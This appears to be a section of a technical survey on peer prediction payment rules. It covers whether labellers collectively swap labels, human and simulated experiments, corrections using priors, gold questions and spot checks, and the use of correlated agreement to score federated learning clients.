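
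## Judging how likely swapping is

No detail-free rule can always pay more for honesty than for a shared swap, so most designers accept that the two pay the same and argue that labellers are unlikely to swap labels. The strength of this argument depends on the payment rule and on who the labellers are.

### The case for accepting the tie

Shnayder and colleagues argue in a footnote that swapping requires coordination and brings no benefit over honesty. Kong and Schoenebeck add that it seems unnatural and risky, and takes as much effort as telling the truth. A labeller who cares only about her pay therefore has little reason to swap.

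A shared swap may also do little harm, because the payer can undo it by exchanging the two labels. Feng and colleagues note that knowing which signal is more common may be enough to reveal the swap. If people instead chose labels without looking at what they were labeling, nobody can recover anything from those labels.

### Testing the premises

Swapping needs coordination under the agreement rule, where someone who swaps alone loses money, but not under the determinant rule or correlated agreement (CA) with a table estimated for each pair.

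Even then, a labeller gains nothing by swapping her labels alone, so a lone swap is more likely to be a mistake, such as misreading the instructions. Her low pay could alert her to the problem under the agreement rule, but she would never notice it under a per-pair rule.

Lone swaps are also harder to repair. Suppose labellers judge 90% of images correctly, their errors are independent, and the company takes the majority label from three of them. If all labellers are honest, the majority is right 97% of the time. If 20% of them swap their labels, this falls to 83%. Swapping every label in the dataset would make most of them wrong, so the company has to find out which labellers swapped.

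The claim that swapping brings no benefit is also true only of some rules. One exception is the peer truth serum, which Faltings, Pu and colleagues (2014), in *Incentives to Counter Bias in Human Computation*, tested on paid workers. It pays for matching a peer, and pays more if the answer is rare in a published distribution. Suppose each match earns 1 divided by the published frequency of that answer. Under the running prior, the average payments are:

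- **Both honest:** 0.40/0.55 + 0.30/0.45 = 1.39
- **Both flip:** 0.30/0.55 + 0.40/0.45 = 1.43

Flippers earn more because they use the rarer label for the more common signal, and flipping is also an equilibrium here. In *Incentives for Effort in Crowdsourcing Using the Peer Truth Serum*, Radanovic, Faltings and Jurca (2016) instead calculate the frequencies from the workers' own reports, because workers who know the published distribution can all report its rarest answer. This change also makes flipping and honest reporting pay the same again, since the frequencies now swap along with the labels.

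If flipping and honesty pay the same, even a tiny outside benefit from flipping makes it the better choice. Shnayder and colleagues assume that labellers care about their reports only because of the payment, which excludes a reviewer who wants to send more customers to a particular restaurant. Under the agreement rule, a labeller who flips alone loses 0.39 per bonus task, but the loss shrinks as others join in. Once 40% of the group flips, flipping earns only 0.078 less than honesty.

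But most outside motives concern particular items, and a consistent swap wouldn't serve them. A reviewer who always praises a friend's restaurant, but is honest about the other 19 she reviews, loses 5% of her pay under the agreement rule. A complete swap mainly helps someone who wants the whole dataset to be wrong, such as a competitor, or a federated learning participant who reverses the sign of every contribution.

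Finally, swapping seems unnatural to people because they already know what "violent" means. A program that outputs 0 or 1 and has learned only from its payments doesn't start with that knowledge, so neither way of assigning 0 and 1 is more natural or takes more work. Several copies of the same program can also make the same swap without communicating.

### Experiments with people

Gao and colleagues tested peer prediction with a game on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. In the game's story, children go trick-or-treating at one of two houses, chosen with equal probability. One house gives M&M's 20% of the time and the other 70% of the time, and both give gummy bears otherwise. Each player secretly receives one sweet and tells a clown which kind it was. The clown pays the players according to their claims.

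In the main experiment, 1,988 people played 861 games. Under peer prediction, groups of three or four stayed together for 20 or 30 rounds. Players could not talk but could see a summary of one another's earlier claims. The instructions made clear that players could claim either sweet. Each player received $1 plus a bonus equal to their average reward per round.

| Payment | Average reward if all are honest | Games that settled on honesty | What else happened |
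|---|---|---|---|
| Three players, highest reward for matching on M&M's | $0.91 | 5% or fewer | In 46% of games, everyone ended up claiming M&M's |
| Three players, equal rewards for matching on either sweet | $0.98 | under 4% | In 36% of games, everyone ended up claiming gummy bears |
| Four players, unanimous claims not an equilibrium | about $0.90 | none | More than half of players answered almost at random |
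| Four players, unanimous claims pay very little | $0.50 | none | 26% of players ended up always claiming M&M's |
| Flat payment, playing alone | $0.90 | not applicable | Two thirds of players were honest throughout |

The first two rows show that people can coordinate without talking. But players can easily see from past claims that everyone is saying "M&M's". Flipping is harder to spot, because nobody sees the other players' sweets. A player could recognise a flipper only by noticing that someone's claims matched her own sweets about 37% of the time instead of 63%.

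The researchers could have detected flipping, because they knew which sweet each player had received. They found four typical strategies for each payment scheme using a hidden Markov model, a statistical method for inferring changing strategies from a series of choices. None of the strategies under peer prediction was close to flipping.

Low pay does not explain this. If everyone had flipped, players would have earned $0.94 on average in the first version of the game, slightly more than from honesty, and in the second and third versions they would have earned the same as from honesty. Gao and colleagues mention that flipping by everyone was an equilibrium in the third version, and the payment tables show that it was also one in the first two.

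However, players in the first version could earn $1.50 by all claiming M&M's, so they had little reason to choose either honesty or flipping. Their behaviour is weak evidence of how people would act under the agreement rule, which pays nothing for constant answers. A model with only four strategies could also miss a few flippers.

Something close to flipping appeared under the flat payment. Players using one of the four estimated strategies claimed M&M's 16% of the time when they received M&M's and 96% of the time when they received gummy bears. In the earlier notation, a = 0.16 − 0.96 = −0.80. Gao and colleagues classify this as a mixed strategy and do not discuss it. Since two thirds of the players were honest throughout, at most a third could have used it. Those who did earned the same as everyone else, so at least some people seem to swap labels when doing so doesn't lower their pay.

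Faltings and colleagues argued that this experiment was unlike ordinary online work because it was a repeated game and took little effort. They instead asked workers to count the cameras, phones and similar devices in a photo of a crowd. The correct answer was 34. They tested 14 combinations of payments and hints, with about 100 tasks for each. To mislead some workers, they told them that such images contained an average of 60 devices.

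With a flat payment and the misleading hint, the average answer was off by 5.6 devices. A fixed bonus for matching another worker to within one device reduced the error to 3.3. A simplified peer truth serum, which paid 6 cents for most matches but only 1 cent for matches near the suggested number, reduced it to 0.8. Workers could have earned the larger bonus by agreeing on an arbitrary number, but their most common answer was the correct count.

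This experiment could not have identified an individual swap. Each worker gave only one number, so a worker who consistently exchanged numbers would look the same as one who had miscounted. If everyone had swapped, the average would probably have moved far from 34, and under the peer truth serum it didn't. But the workers had little chance to coordinate, since they didn't see one another's answers and had many numbers to choose from. The result is reassuring for one-off counting tasks, but it is weak evidence about people who answer thousands of yes-or-no questions.

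### When labellers follow their pay

Many of Gao and colleagues' players changed strategies during the game. A simple model shows where such changes lead under the agreement rule. As before, a and b measure how strongly Alice and Bob lean towards honesty, from 1 (always honest) to −1 (always flipping), and each earns 2dab on average.

If Alice increases a slightly, her expected payment changes at a rate of 2db. For Bob, the rate is 2da. Suppose that after each round they adjust their strategies by exactly these amounts:

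- New a = a + 2db
- New b = b + 2da

Adding and subtracting the two equations gives:

- New (a + b) = (1 + 2d)(a + b)
- New (a − b) = (1 − 2d)(a − b)

Under the running prior, 2d is 0.195, so each round the sum a + b moves 19.5% further from zero and the difference between the labellers shrinks by 19.5%. This continues until one labeller reaches 1 or −1, and the other soon follows. Both end up honest if a + b is positive at the start, and both end up flipping if it is negative.

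The table gives an example of each. In the first, a + b starts at 0.4. In the second, it starts at −0.2.

| After round | First example: Alice | First example: Bob | Second example: Alice | Second example: Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | −0.20 | 0.60 | −0.80 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 0.35 | −0.01 | −0.48 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | −0.51 | −0.67 |
| 14 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

Alice starts with the same strategy in both examples. In the second, she ends up flipping because Bob leans more strongly towards flipping than she does towards honesty.

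If a + b is exactly zero, both labellers drift towards uninformed answers, but even a tiny disturbance sends them towards honesty or flipping instead. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* proposes judging which equilibria to expect in practice by this kind of stability. Here, that test rules out the uninformed equilibrium but doesn't show which of the other two is more likely.

In a large group with random pairing, each person responds to whether the group leans on average towards honest or swapped labels, and that initial lean grows. If people begin by using words in their ordinary sense, the group moves towards honesty.

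A per-pair rule doesn't have this effect. The expected payment under estimated CA is 2d|ab|, so each labeller earns more by strengthening whatever lean they already have. In the first example, Alice would become fully honest and Bob, who started at only −0.20, would end up flipping every label.

### Simulations and proofs about learning

*Measuring Performance Of Peer Prediction Mechanisms Using Replicator Dynamics* (Shnayder, Frongillo and Parkes, 2016) simulates how strategies spread through large groups of labellers. In replicator dynamics, labellers gradually switch to better-paid strategies, so a strategy becomes more common if it pays more than the group's average and less common if it pays less. For each payment rule, the paper estimates honesty's *basin of attraction*, the share of possible starting mixtures of strategies from which everyone ends up honest.

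Under output agreement, everyone could end up giving the same answer regardless of what they saw, even when at least half of the group started out honest. But under the agreement rule with two labels, the group became honest from every starting mixture.

However, these two-label simulations included only honesty and the two constant answers. The researchers left out relabellings because they considered them "unnatural in practice" and because relabellings paid no more than the other strategies. Under replicator dynamics, a strategy that nobody uses at the start cannot appear later.

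Let h be the share of honest labellers and f the share of flippers. Under the running prior, honest labellers earn 0.195(h − f), flippers earn the negative of that, and labellers who give constant answers earn zero. Whichever of honesty and flipping starts with the larger share therefore takes over. If every starting mixture of the four strategies is equally likely, each takes over half the time, so adding flipping shrinks honesty's basin from 100% to 50%. Real groups may be much more likely to start out mostly honest.

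The researchers also tested the rules on models built from the 104 online-course questions described earlier, using 100 random starting mixtures for each question. CA was among the best at leading groups to honesty. But the researchers subtracted a tiny amount from the simulated pay of anyone who looked at the work and then misreported it, on the grounds that honesty is simpler. In one of their three-label examples, merging two labels under CA pays exactly as much as honesty, and only this deduction leads the group to honesty. The simulations therefore assume that people break ties in favour of honesty, so they aren't evidence that people do.

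Feng and colleagues prove a result about individual learners, Alice and Bob, who label one image per round. Each earns 1 if their report matches the other's current report and loses 1 if it matches the other's previous one. Both track what each of the four basic strategies would have earned so far, and are more likely to choose strategies with higher totals.

By the theorem, this leads to "truthful convergence" under certain conditions, but Feng and colleagues define that term to include both labellers always flipping.

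The main steps of the proof are:

1. Constant answers never build up a large total. If Alice always says "no", she gains 1 whenever Bob says "no", but loses 1 in the following round. These amounts cancel, so her total stays between −1 and 1.
2. The totals for honesty and flipping always add up to zero. At least one is therefore zero or higher, and the labeller chooses that strategy at least a quarter of the time.
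3. If honesty is far ahead for Alice while flipping is far ahead for Bob, both leads tend to shrink. Under the running prior, Alice's shrinks by about 0.39 per round, so the two cannot remain mismatched forever.
4. Once both lean strongly in the same direction, the lead tends to grow by about 0.39 per round. This makes them even more likely to continue with the same strategy.

Chance in the early rounds decides which strategy wins. The learning rule treats all four strategies alike and all totals start at zero, so flipping is as likely to win as honesty, apart from the effect of an arbitrary convention for scoring the first round.

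The result doesn't extend to every reasonable way of learning. A labeller has *no regret* if, in the long run, they could not have earned noticeably more on average by sticking to any single strategy. Feng and colleagues show that labellers can meet this standard while following a prearranged list of answers and ignoring the images.

The original 2022 version of the theorem also needed a correction. The revised version requires the chance of choosing another strategy to fall quickly enough as one strategy's lead grows. Otherwise, labellers may almost always choose the leading strategy but never stop trying others.

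The accompanying simulations (400 runs of 800 rounds for each learning method) don't show how often labellers flip, because they count any shared final strategy as convergence, even a constant answer. They also don't meet the theorem's assumptions because of an error in the signal probabilities.

### When accepting the tie is reasonable

A payer can reasonably accept the tie if all of these conditions hold:

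- **A lone swap loses money.** The payer fixes the match table in advance, or pools reports from a large group that is mostly honest. The table treats no two labels as interchangeable.
- **A shared swap pays no more than honesty.** The payer has checked this using the actual formula and realistic label frequencies, especially if rare answers earn more.
- **The labels have clear meanings.** Labellers already understand the words in the same way, and a trial run has shown that they don't misread the instructions or the answer buttons.
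- **Most labellers start out honest.** The payer pairs them at random across the whole group, so that a few flippers can't settle into separate pairs.
- **Nobody benefits from wrong labels.** Labellers have no outside reason to spoil the dataset, and no shared software could swap the labels for many of them at once.
- **The payer could detect and correct a shared swap.** For example, the payer reliably knows which label should be more common, or has a few gold questions, which are tasks with known answers.

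## Using outside knowledge to break the tie

A payer can't always tell from the reports alone whether everyone has swapped the labels. Ruling this out requires outside information, such as which label is more common or the right answers to some of the tasks.

A payer who only wants usable data can let labellers swap labels, detect the swap, and reverse it afterwards without changing anyone's pay. A more ambitious payer can make a shared swap pay less than honesty, but swapping may still be an equilibrium, in which case a labeller whose peers all swap would still earn most by swapping too. The most ambitious aim is to remove that equilibrium, so that honesty pays best even when everyone else swaps.

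### Counting the labels

Under the running prior, honest labellers say "no" to 55% of images and flippers say "no" to 45%. A payer who knows only that honest labellers should say "no" more often than "yes" can check whether "no" makes up more than half of someone's reports. With 270 images, chance typically moves that share by about 3 percentage points, and the halfway mark is 5 points away, so the test is wrong about 5% of the time. The number of reports needed depends heavily on how unequal the labels are:

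| Share of the more common label | Reports needed for a 5% error rate |
|---|---|
| 70% | 15 |
| 60% | 65 |
| 55% | 270 |
| 52% | 1,700 |
| 50% | no number is enough |

The reports must be about different images. Ten labellers who all judge the same 27 images provide less information than one who judges 270, because their answers are correlated.

The test also assumes that the payer knows how often labellers should use each label. Often the payer only knows roughly how common each kind of image is. Suppose 40% of the images are violent, and cautious labellers say "yes" to 90% of the violent ones and 30% of the harmless ones, so they say "yes" to 54% of all images. A payer who knows that most images are harmless would wrongly conclude that these labellers are flipping.

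### Surrogate scoring rules

Liu, Wang and Chen (2020), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules*, avoid this mistake by estimating how often labellers err. The payer only needs to know whether more or less than half of the images are violent. In their method, labellers report probabilities, and each one is converted to a "yes" with that probability and a "no" otherwise. The same calculation works with plain labels.

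Three labellers judge each image, and their errors are independent once the truth is fixed. The payer records how often one labeller says "yes" (m₁), how often two both do (m₂), and how often all three do (m₃). If a share s of images is violent, and labellers say "yes" to violent images with probability u and to harmless ones with probability w, then:

- m₁ = su + (1 − s)w
- m₂ = su² + (1 − s)w²
- m₃ = su³ + (1 − s)w³

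These equations give the sum and product of the two rates:

- u + w = (m₃ − m₁m₂) / (m₂ − m₁²)
- uw = (m₁m₃ − m₂²) / (m₂ − m₁²)

For the cautious labellers, m₁ = 0.54, m₂ = 0.378 and m₃ = 0.3078. The two rates therefore have a sum of 1.2 and a product of 0.27, so they are 0.9 and 0.3. To produce an overall rate of 0.54, 40% of images must have the higher rate and 60% the lower one.

The equations don't determine which group of images is violent. Perhaps 40% of images are violent and the labellers usually recognise them, or 60% are violent and the labellers call most of them harmless, as flippers would. Liu and colleagues proved that comparing four or more labellers doesn't help distinguish these explanations. But if the payer knows that violent images are in the minority, only the first is possible.

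The payer can now correct for a peer's mistakes. Suppose the aim is to pay Alice 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one. The following payments do this on average:

| Alice reports | Peer reports "yes" | Peer reports "no" |
|---|---|---|
| "yes" | +1.17 | −0.50 |
| "no" | −0.17 | +1.50 |

On a violent image, the peer says "yes" 90% of the time, so Alice earns on average 0.9 × 1.17 − 0.1 × 0.50 = 1 by saying "yes" and 0 by saying "no". On a harmless image, the payoffs are reversed. If she is as accurate as the others, she earns on average 0.78 by answering honestly and 0.22 by flipping her answers.

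If all her peers flip, they say "yes" to 10% of violent images and 70% of harmless ones. The payer repeats the calculation and uses the same one bit of knowledge, that violent images are the minority, to work out that the peers' answers are reversed. The two columns of the payment table then swap, and Alice still earns 0.78 by being honest, so everyone flipping is no longer an equilibrium.

With unlimited images and labellers, honesty is strictly the best strategy whatever the others do, as long as the average of their reports is informative about the truth. Liu and colleagues extend this result to large finite numbers of images and labellers, for suitable ways of scoring forecasts. The payer should still check how much a labeller gains by looking at the images. In this example, a labeller who always says "no" earns 0.60 because most images are harmless, so looking adds only 0.18.

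The method fails in several ways:

- If exactly half of the images are violent, both explanations give the same share and the payer's one fact can't choose between them.
- If the payer has the fact wrong, the payments reward the wrong behaviour. Honest labellers earn 0.22 and flippers earn 0.78.
- If labellers share mistakes, for example because they all take stage blood for real blood, the two groups that the equations find may not be violent and harmless images.
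- If close to half of the labellers flip, the two rates nearly coincide. The correction then divides by a number close to zero, and the payments become very erratic.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on 14 sets of human forecasts. Seven came from forecasting projects that covered mainly world events, and seven from MIT studies on subjects such as state capitals and art prices. They estimated each forecaster's score from other people's forecasts alone and compared it with the true score, which was based on the correct answers. On average, a difference of 1 in the true score corresponded to about 0.8 in the estimate. For two of the three scoring rules, the correlation between the two scores exceeded 0.8 in nine datasets. The best of four rival methods reached that level in at most six, the determinant rule in at most two, and correlated agreement in none, although these rivals were not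 designed to recover such scores. Because the forecasts already existed, the test shows how well the method measures accuracy but not how people would respond to being paid by it.

### Knowing the full prior

A payer who knows how often each pair of signals occurs can choose a separate payment for each pair of reports. Kong and colleagues do this for two labels. They pair each labeller with a random peer on a single image, so the payer doesn't need other images for comparison.

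The payer can use the prior either to make flipping pay less or to stop it being an equilibrium. Here is one set of payments for each aim under the running prior:

| | Flip pays less | Flip is not an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "no" | 1 | 0.88 |
| Both say "yes" | 0.83 | 1 |
| Labeller says "yes", peer says "no" | 0 | 0.40 |
| Labeller says "no", peer says "yes" | 0 | 0 |
| **Average if all are honest** | 0.649 | 0.712 |
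| **Average if all flip** | 0.632 | 0.724 |

In the first design, flippers earn less because they produce fewer "no" pairs, which pay more. But when everyone else flips, flipping is still the best response.

In the second, a group that flipped would earn slightly more than an honest one, but its members would have a reason to stop. If everyone else flips and Alice sees violence, she expects her peer to say "no" two thirds of the time. Saying "no" earns her 0.88 × 2/3 = 0.587, while saying "yes" earns 0.40 × 2/3 + 1/3 = 0.600, so she does better by reporting the violence.

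That margin is small and depends on the payer knowing the prior almost exactly. If someone who sees violence can expect a peer to have seen it 68% of the time instead of 67%, flipping becomes an equilibrium again, and the better-paid one. The first design is safer when the payer's knowledge is approximate.

Labellers can still earn 1 by all saying "no" in the first design or all saying "yes" in the second. Kong and colleagues fix this by deducting from a labeller's payment whenever all the *other* labellers give the same answer. Alice can't affect this deduction, so her best report doesn't change. In general, a payment that depends only on other people's reports changes how much each equilibrium pays, but not which strategies are equilibria.

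Suppose the deduction is 0.4 and the group is large enough that honest peers are unanimous on only 1% of images. Honest labellers lose 0.004 on average, while those who always give the same answer lose the full 0.4. Honesty is then the best-paid equilibrium in both designs. In a small group, honest labellers often agree by chance and would lose too much. Kong and colleagues calculate that 30 labellers are enough for one rather unfavourable prior, but no such design works with only two.

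The earlier version of the agreement rule, with a bonus whenever a peer says "no", uses the same device. The payer only has to know that "no" is the more common signal. A larger bonus widens the gap between honesty and flipping, but under the running prior it has to stay below about 0.43, because above that always saying "no" would pay more than honesty.

None of these designs separates honesty from flipping if the two labels are equally common. Kong and colleagues leave the case of three or more labels to future work. Higher pay for honesty helps only if labellers know about it. Kong and colleagues point out that players in the trick-or-treat experiment saw the payments but received no hint that honesty was an equilibrium, whereas a real surveyor would have every reason to tell people this.

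### Cheap features that nobody asked about

Knowing the prior doesn't protect the payer from labellers who answer a different question. Suppose half of the images are dark, and Alice and Bob both say "yes" to the dark ones without checking for violence. They always match on a shared image and match half the time on unrelated ones, so the agreement rule pays them 0.5 per bonus task. Honest labellers earn 0.195 and have to look more carefully. Shuffling the images doesn't help, because Alice and Bob can still see which ones are dark.

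Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) make this a general objection to detail-free rules in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*. Students grading one another's essays, for example, can notice length, formatting or grammatical errors at a glance. The usual guarantees assume that each labeller has only one signal per task, so they don't cover such shortcuts.

They prove this by supposing there is a feature that takes no effort to observe and has exactly the same joint distribution as the signals the payer wants. Reports based on the feature look the same as honest ones, so they earn the same. All the labellers are therefore better off reporting the feature, since it saves them the effort of looking properly. Even a payer who knew the full prior couldn't tell the difference.

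To find out whether labellers are reporting violence, darkness or the opposite of violence, the payer has to compare some of their answers with the truth.

### Gold questions

The payer can mix gold questions (tasks with known answers) into a labeller's batch and check whether she gets most of them right. If her accuracy is 80% when she answers honestly, it falls to 20% when she flips her labels. With 11 gold questions, this majority test misclassifies an honest or flipping labeller about 1.2% of the time.

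| Labeller's accuracy when honest | Error with 5 gold questions | Error with 11 gold questions |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.9% | 0.03% |
| 80% | 5.8% | 1.2% |
| 70% | 16% | 7.8% |

Checking answers against gold questions works even when the two labels are equally common, unlike counting labels. The gold questions should include both violent and harmless images, since someone who always says "no" would pass a test made up only of harmless images. With more than two labels, the questions need to cover every label that might be involved in a swap, because leopard photos can't reveal that someone has exchanged "ape" and "monkey".

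If the payer is sure that all labellers follow the same convention, 11 gold answers from one person are enough to decode everyone's labels. If labellers may swap individually, each needs a test, so a thousand labellers must give 11,000 answers that the payer already knows. *Deep Bayesian Trust* (Goel and Faltings, 2018) adds that labellers can recognise gold questions when a payer keeps reusing them. A labeller who recognises them can answer those honestly and the rest however she likes.

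### Paying by spot checks

Gold questions can also determine pay. In the simple scheme that Gao and colleagues analyse, the payer checks each report with some fixed probability, using a trusted evaluator such as a teaching assistant. A checked report earns money for agreeing with the trusted one, and an unchecked report earns a flat amount, so a labeller's pay doesn't depend on other labellers' reports.

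Suppose half of the images are violent, labellers are right 80% of the time and the evaluator is always right. The payer uses the agreement rule with the evaluator as the peer, so that constant answers stay worthless. When the payer checks a report, an honest one earns 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 on average, a flipped one earns −0.3 and one based on darkness earns 0. If a labeller needs 0.03 to make up for the effort of looking, the payer has to check at least 10% of reports. Above that rate, reporting honestly is the labeller's best choice whatever anyone else does.

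Using the agreement rule to reward the other 90% of reports makes bad equilibria harder to remove, even though paying a flat amount for them seems wasteful. If everyone else flips, Alice loses 0.36 by being honest on an unchecked image and gains 0.6 on a checked one, so she earns more by being honest only if the payer checks more than 37.5% of reports. If everyone else reports darkness, the payer has to check about 66% under the combined scheme to make Alice look for violence instead. Even making an honest group better off than a group that reports darkness requires checking about 56%.

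Gao and colleagues prove a general version of this result. A combined scheme needs at least as many checks to make honesty the best equilibrium for everyone as the flat-pay scheme needs to make it a dominant strategy. This holds under conditions that every detail-free mechanism they examined satisfies. Peer payments reward people for doing what the group does, so the checks have to outweigh that reward before anyone will leave a bad equilibrium. They also report that a peer-grading system with spot checks and flat pay worked well over three years in a large class.

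For flips alone, the comparison depends on whether the payer wants to make flipping pay less than honesty or to remove the equilibrium altogether. In a combined scheme, even a few checks make flipping pay less, because flippers lose money whenever the payer checks them. Removing the equilibrium requires the 37.5%.

The result also assumes that the payer wants to minimise checks and doesn't care how much labellers earn, which fits grades or points better than cash. *Spot Check Equivalence* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compares payment rules by how cheaply they motivate effort. It cites simulations in which peer prediction did about as well as checking 20% of tasks, provided that labellers were already working fairly hard. It also notes that harsh fines would let a payer use very few checks, but that pay can't be negative in most real applications. Its model assumes that labellers report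 what they see, so it measures how well a rule motivates effort and doesn't cover swapping.

### Spreading trust from a few checked labellers

Goel and Faltings try to keep the strength of gold questions without testing everyone. The payer checks a few workers and then uses their answers to other tasks to judge more workers:

1. A few workers answer gold questions along with new tasks, and the payer estimates how often each reports the right label for each true answer.
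2. The next workers receive some of those new tasks. From how often a worker agrees with the one already assessed, the payer calculates the newcomer's accuracy.
3. The newcomers' answers to further tasks serve to assess the following round, and so on.

With two labels, a worker's pay is proportional to her accuracy on violent images plus her accuracy on harmless ones, minus 1. Someone who is right 80% of the time on both earns 0.6 units, someone with the same ability who swaps the labels earns −0.6, and someone who always gives the same answer earns 0.

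The chain can pass through a flipper, and it fails only at a worker whose answers carry no information about the truth. Suppose the gold questions show that Carol is right only 20% of the time, and Dave agrees with her on 32% of their shared tasks. If Dave's accuracy is x on both labels, then 0.2x + 0.8(1 − x) = 0.32, which gives x = 0.8. Dave is labelling honestly and Carol is flipping, so the payer can pay Dave in full.

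If the pay covers the effort and a worker can judge images better than chance, honesty is therefore strictly best for that worker, whatever consistent strategies the others use. The proof also requires many shared tasks, errors that are independent given the truth, and knowledge of how common each true answer is, which the payer can estimate from the gold questions.

In simulations with two labels, Goel and Faltings hired 5, 25, 125 and 625 workers in successive rounds. Each worker was equally likely to be honest, to ignore the task or to flip the labels. Honest workers earned money on average, those who ignored the task earned about zero, and those who flipped the labels lost money. Thirty gold tasks, given only to the first five workers, were enough to assess all 780.

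An earlier scheme by de Alfaro and colleagues also passes trust down a hierarchy, with trusted evaluators assessing only the top level. But workers must know their own level, and those lower down receive less accurate assessments. In the design by Goel and Faltings, a worker's expected pay doesn't depend on her peer's ability or honesty.

With a limited number of tasks, an error in one worker's estimated accuracy carries over to the next worker's estimate. If the payer overestimates Carol's accuracy as 25%, the same 32% agreement makes Dave look 86% accurate instead of 80%. If chance makes a barely competent worker look like a flipper, everyone whose assessment depends on that worker gets the wrong sign, and honest people lose money. Two honest people who misjudge the same images also agree more often than their accuracy would suggest, so the payer overestimates the second one's accuracy.

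## Machine labellers

In federated learning, the labellers are programs. A server sends the current model to its clients, each client trains it further on data that stays on its own machines, and the server averages the changes that come back. Clients such as hospitals or phone owners may want payment for this work. But the server has no access to their data, and it often has no test set to measure each client's contribution.

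Peer prediction applies if the server can treat each client's work as a batch of labels. Every client's model can label the same images, which have no known answers. Each image is then a task, and the predicted class is the report. Alternatively, each of the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) can be a task, and the client's report is the direction or rough size of the change it proposes.

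When the tasks are parameters, a client flips its labels by multiplying its whole update by −1, which takes one line of code. The damage is harder to repair than swapped image labels, which a company can rename once it discovers them, because the server has usually averaged a reversed update into the model by the time anyone notices. If five clients should all send the same update and one reverses it, the model moves only (4 − 1)/5 = 60% as far as it should.

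### Two uses of correlated agreement

Liu and Wei (2020), in *Incentives for Federated Learning*, used correlated agreement (CA) to score image classifiers that clients had trained. If the server has the true labels, it uses them in place of a peer's reports. Otherwise, it compares two clients' classifiers with each other.

Liu and Wei define a delta matrix for each pair of clients, based on what their classifiers would honestly predict. They assume that the server already knows the signs of its entries, so the server doesn't estimate the match table from anyone's reports. They prove that with two labels, only identical labels match if both classifiers are better than chance and their errors are independent given the truth. The rule is then the same as the agreement rule, so a client that flips alone loses money.

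Liu and Wei also rewarded only identical labels in their experiments, although the images fall into ten classes. They trained a weaker and a stronger network on 25,000 images each. The networks correctly classified 62% and 77% of the test images, respectively, in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photos. Liu and Wei then altered some of the predictions, in one version by swapping classes within five easily confused pairs at rates from 0 to 50%. Scores mostly fell as the rate rose, but they fluctuated more above 35% when each network was scored only against the other.

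A network that swaps two classes half the time is choosing between them at random, while a complete swap would require a rate of 100%. Under a fixed table, a client's expected pay falls linearly as the swap rate rises, so a complete swap would reduce pay by twice as much as random choice. Under a table estimated from the pair's own reports, pay would fall until the rate reached 50% and then rise back to the honest level at 100%. An experiment that stops at 50% can't show this difference.

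*Data-Free Evaluation of User Contributions in Federated Learning* (Lv, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) does use an estimated match table. Each model parameter is a task, and the server rounds each proposed change to one of a fixed number of levels. Because clients' data can differ greatly, the server estimates a separate table for every pair of clients, using only that pair's updates. As in the detail-free version of CA, it estimates the table for each half of the parameters from the other half.

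A lone client can therefore reverse its update without losing money. If the levels are symmetric around zero, the reversal is a one-to-one relabelling, and the pair's table adapts to it. The client also keeps its influence on the model, because Lv and colleagues use the same scores to weight each update in the average. Their theorem doesn't rule this out, because it guarantees only that a misreport that still depends on the true values can't earn noticeably more than an honest report.

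The experiments tested clients that sent random numbers instead of training or added heavy noise to their updates. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, 20 clients took part in each round. Those sending random numbers received almost no weight when they made up at most 20% of clients, whereas ordinary averaging would have given each a weight of 0.05. On click data from the shopping platform Taobao, the method worked with up to 30%. These results provide little evidence about reversed updates, because random numbers contain no information about a peer's update, while a reversed update contains all of it.

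### Returning to a fixed table

Witt and colleagues proposed Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement (KFCA) in 2026 to remove this weakness. KFCA applies the agreement rule to federated learning. Only identical labels match, and the server averages a client's pay over several randomly chosen peers. Because the server has no table to estimate, computation grows linearly with the number of clients instead of quadratically. The server can also pay two clients as soon as it has their reports.

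KFCA relies on the categorical condition and on an honest majority. To see what the majority contributes, suppose that a share k of the clients all apply the same swap and the rest are honest. Two sums from the delta matrix determine everyone's pay:

- D is the sum of the diagonal entries, which two honest clients earn on average.
- −O is the sum of the entries for signal pairs that produce matching reports when only one of the two clients swaps.

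Two clients that both swap earn D, since their reports match whenever their signals do. The average payments are therefore:

| | Peer is honest (probability 1 − k) | Peer swaps (probability k) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest client | D | −O | (1 − k)D − kO |
| Swapping client | −O | D | kD − (1 − k)O |

Subtracting the second average from the first gives:

Honest client's advantage = (1 − 2k)(D + O)

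Under the running prior, D and O are both 0.195. If 20% of clients flip, the gap is 0.6 × 0.39 = 0.234.

Witt and colleagues state that O is always positive, but with more than two labels this isn't true of swaps that leave some labels unchanged. The gap still has the right sign, because the entries for unchanged labels cancel when O is added to D, but it can be small. Suppose ten digits are equally common and each client reads 80% of them correctly, with errors spread evenly over the other nine. Honest clients earn 0.54 on average. A client that swaps only "4" and "9" while its peers are honest still earns 0.42, or 78% as much.

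Honest clients may also need more than a simple majority. Witt and colleagues prove that, with two equally common labels, honest clients earn a positive amount as long as fewer than half of all clients flip, but their proof assumes that flippers make errors as often as honest clients do. Liu and Wei had already derived a threshold that allows for better-informed attackers. If honest classifiers are right 80% of the time and attackers reverse the predictions of one that is right 95% of the time, honesty is rewarded only while attackers make up less than 40% of the group.

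### Does the categorical condition hold?

Only a minority of the human grading questions described earlier met the categorical condition. The condition is easier to meet when the server keeps only the sign of each proposed change to a parameter, because the only labels are then "raise" and "lower". Witt and colleagues argue that clients' signs tend to agree even if their data differ, because all clients start from the same model and try to reduce the same kind of error.

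They tested this by splitting MNIST among five clients at five levels of unevenness. The condition held for all ten pairs of clients at every level. In the most uneven split, each client's data was heavily skewed towards a few digits, and the shared model reached only 56% accuracy. Honest clients in that split earned 0.039, and a client that deviated alone lost 0.039.

The honest payment of 0.039 is small. If increases and decreases are about equally common, it means that two honest clients agree on roughly 54% of parameters, compared with 50% by chance. A model has thousands of parameters, so the server can measure this difference if the parameters behave like separate tasks. Lv and colleagues also make this assumption. They tested two randomly chosen parameters and found no significant dependence, which is weak evidence for a whole network.

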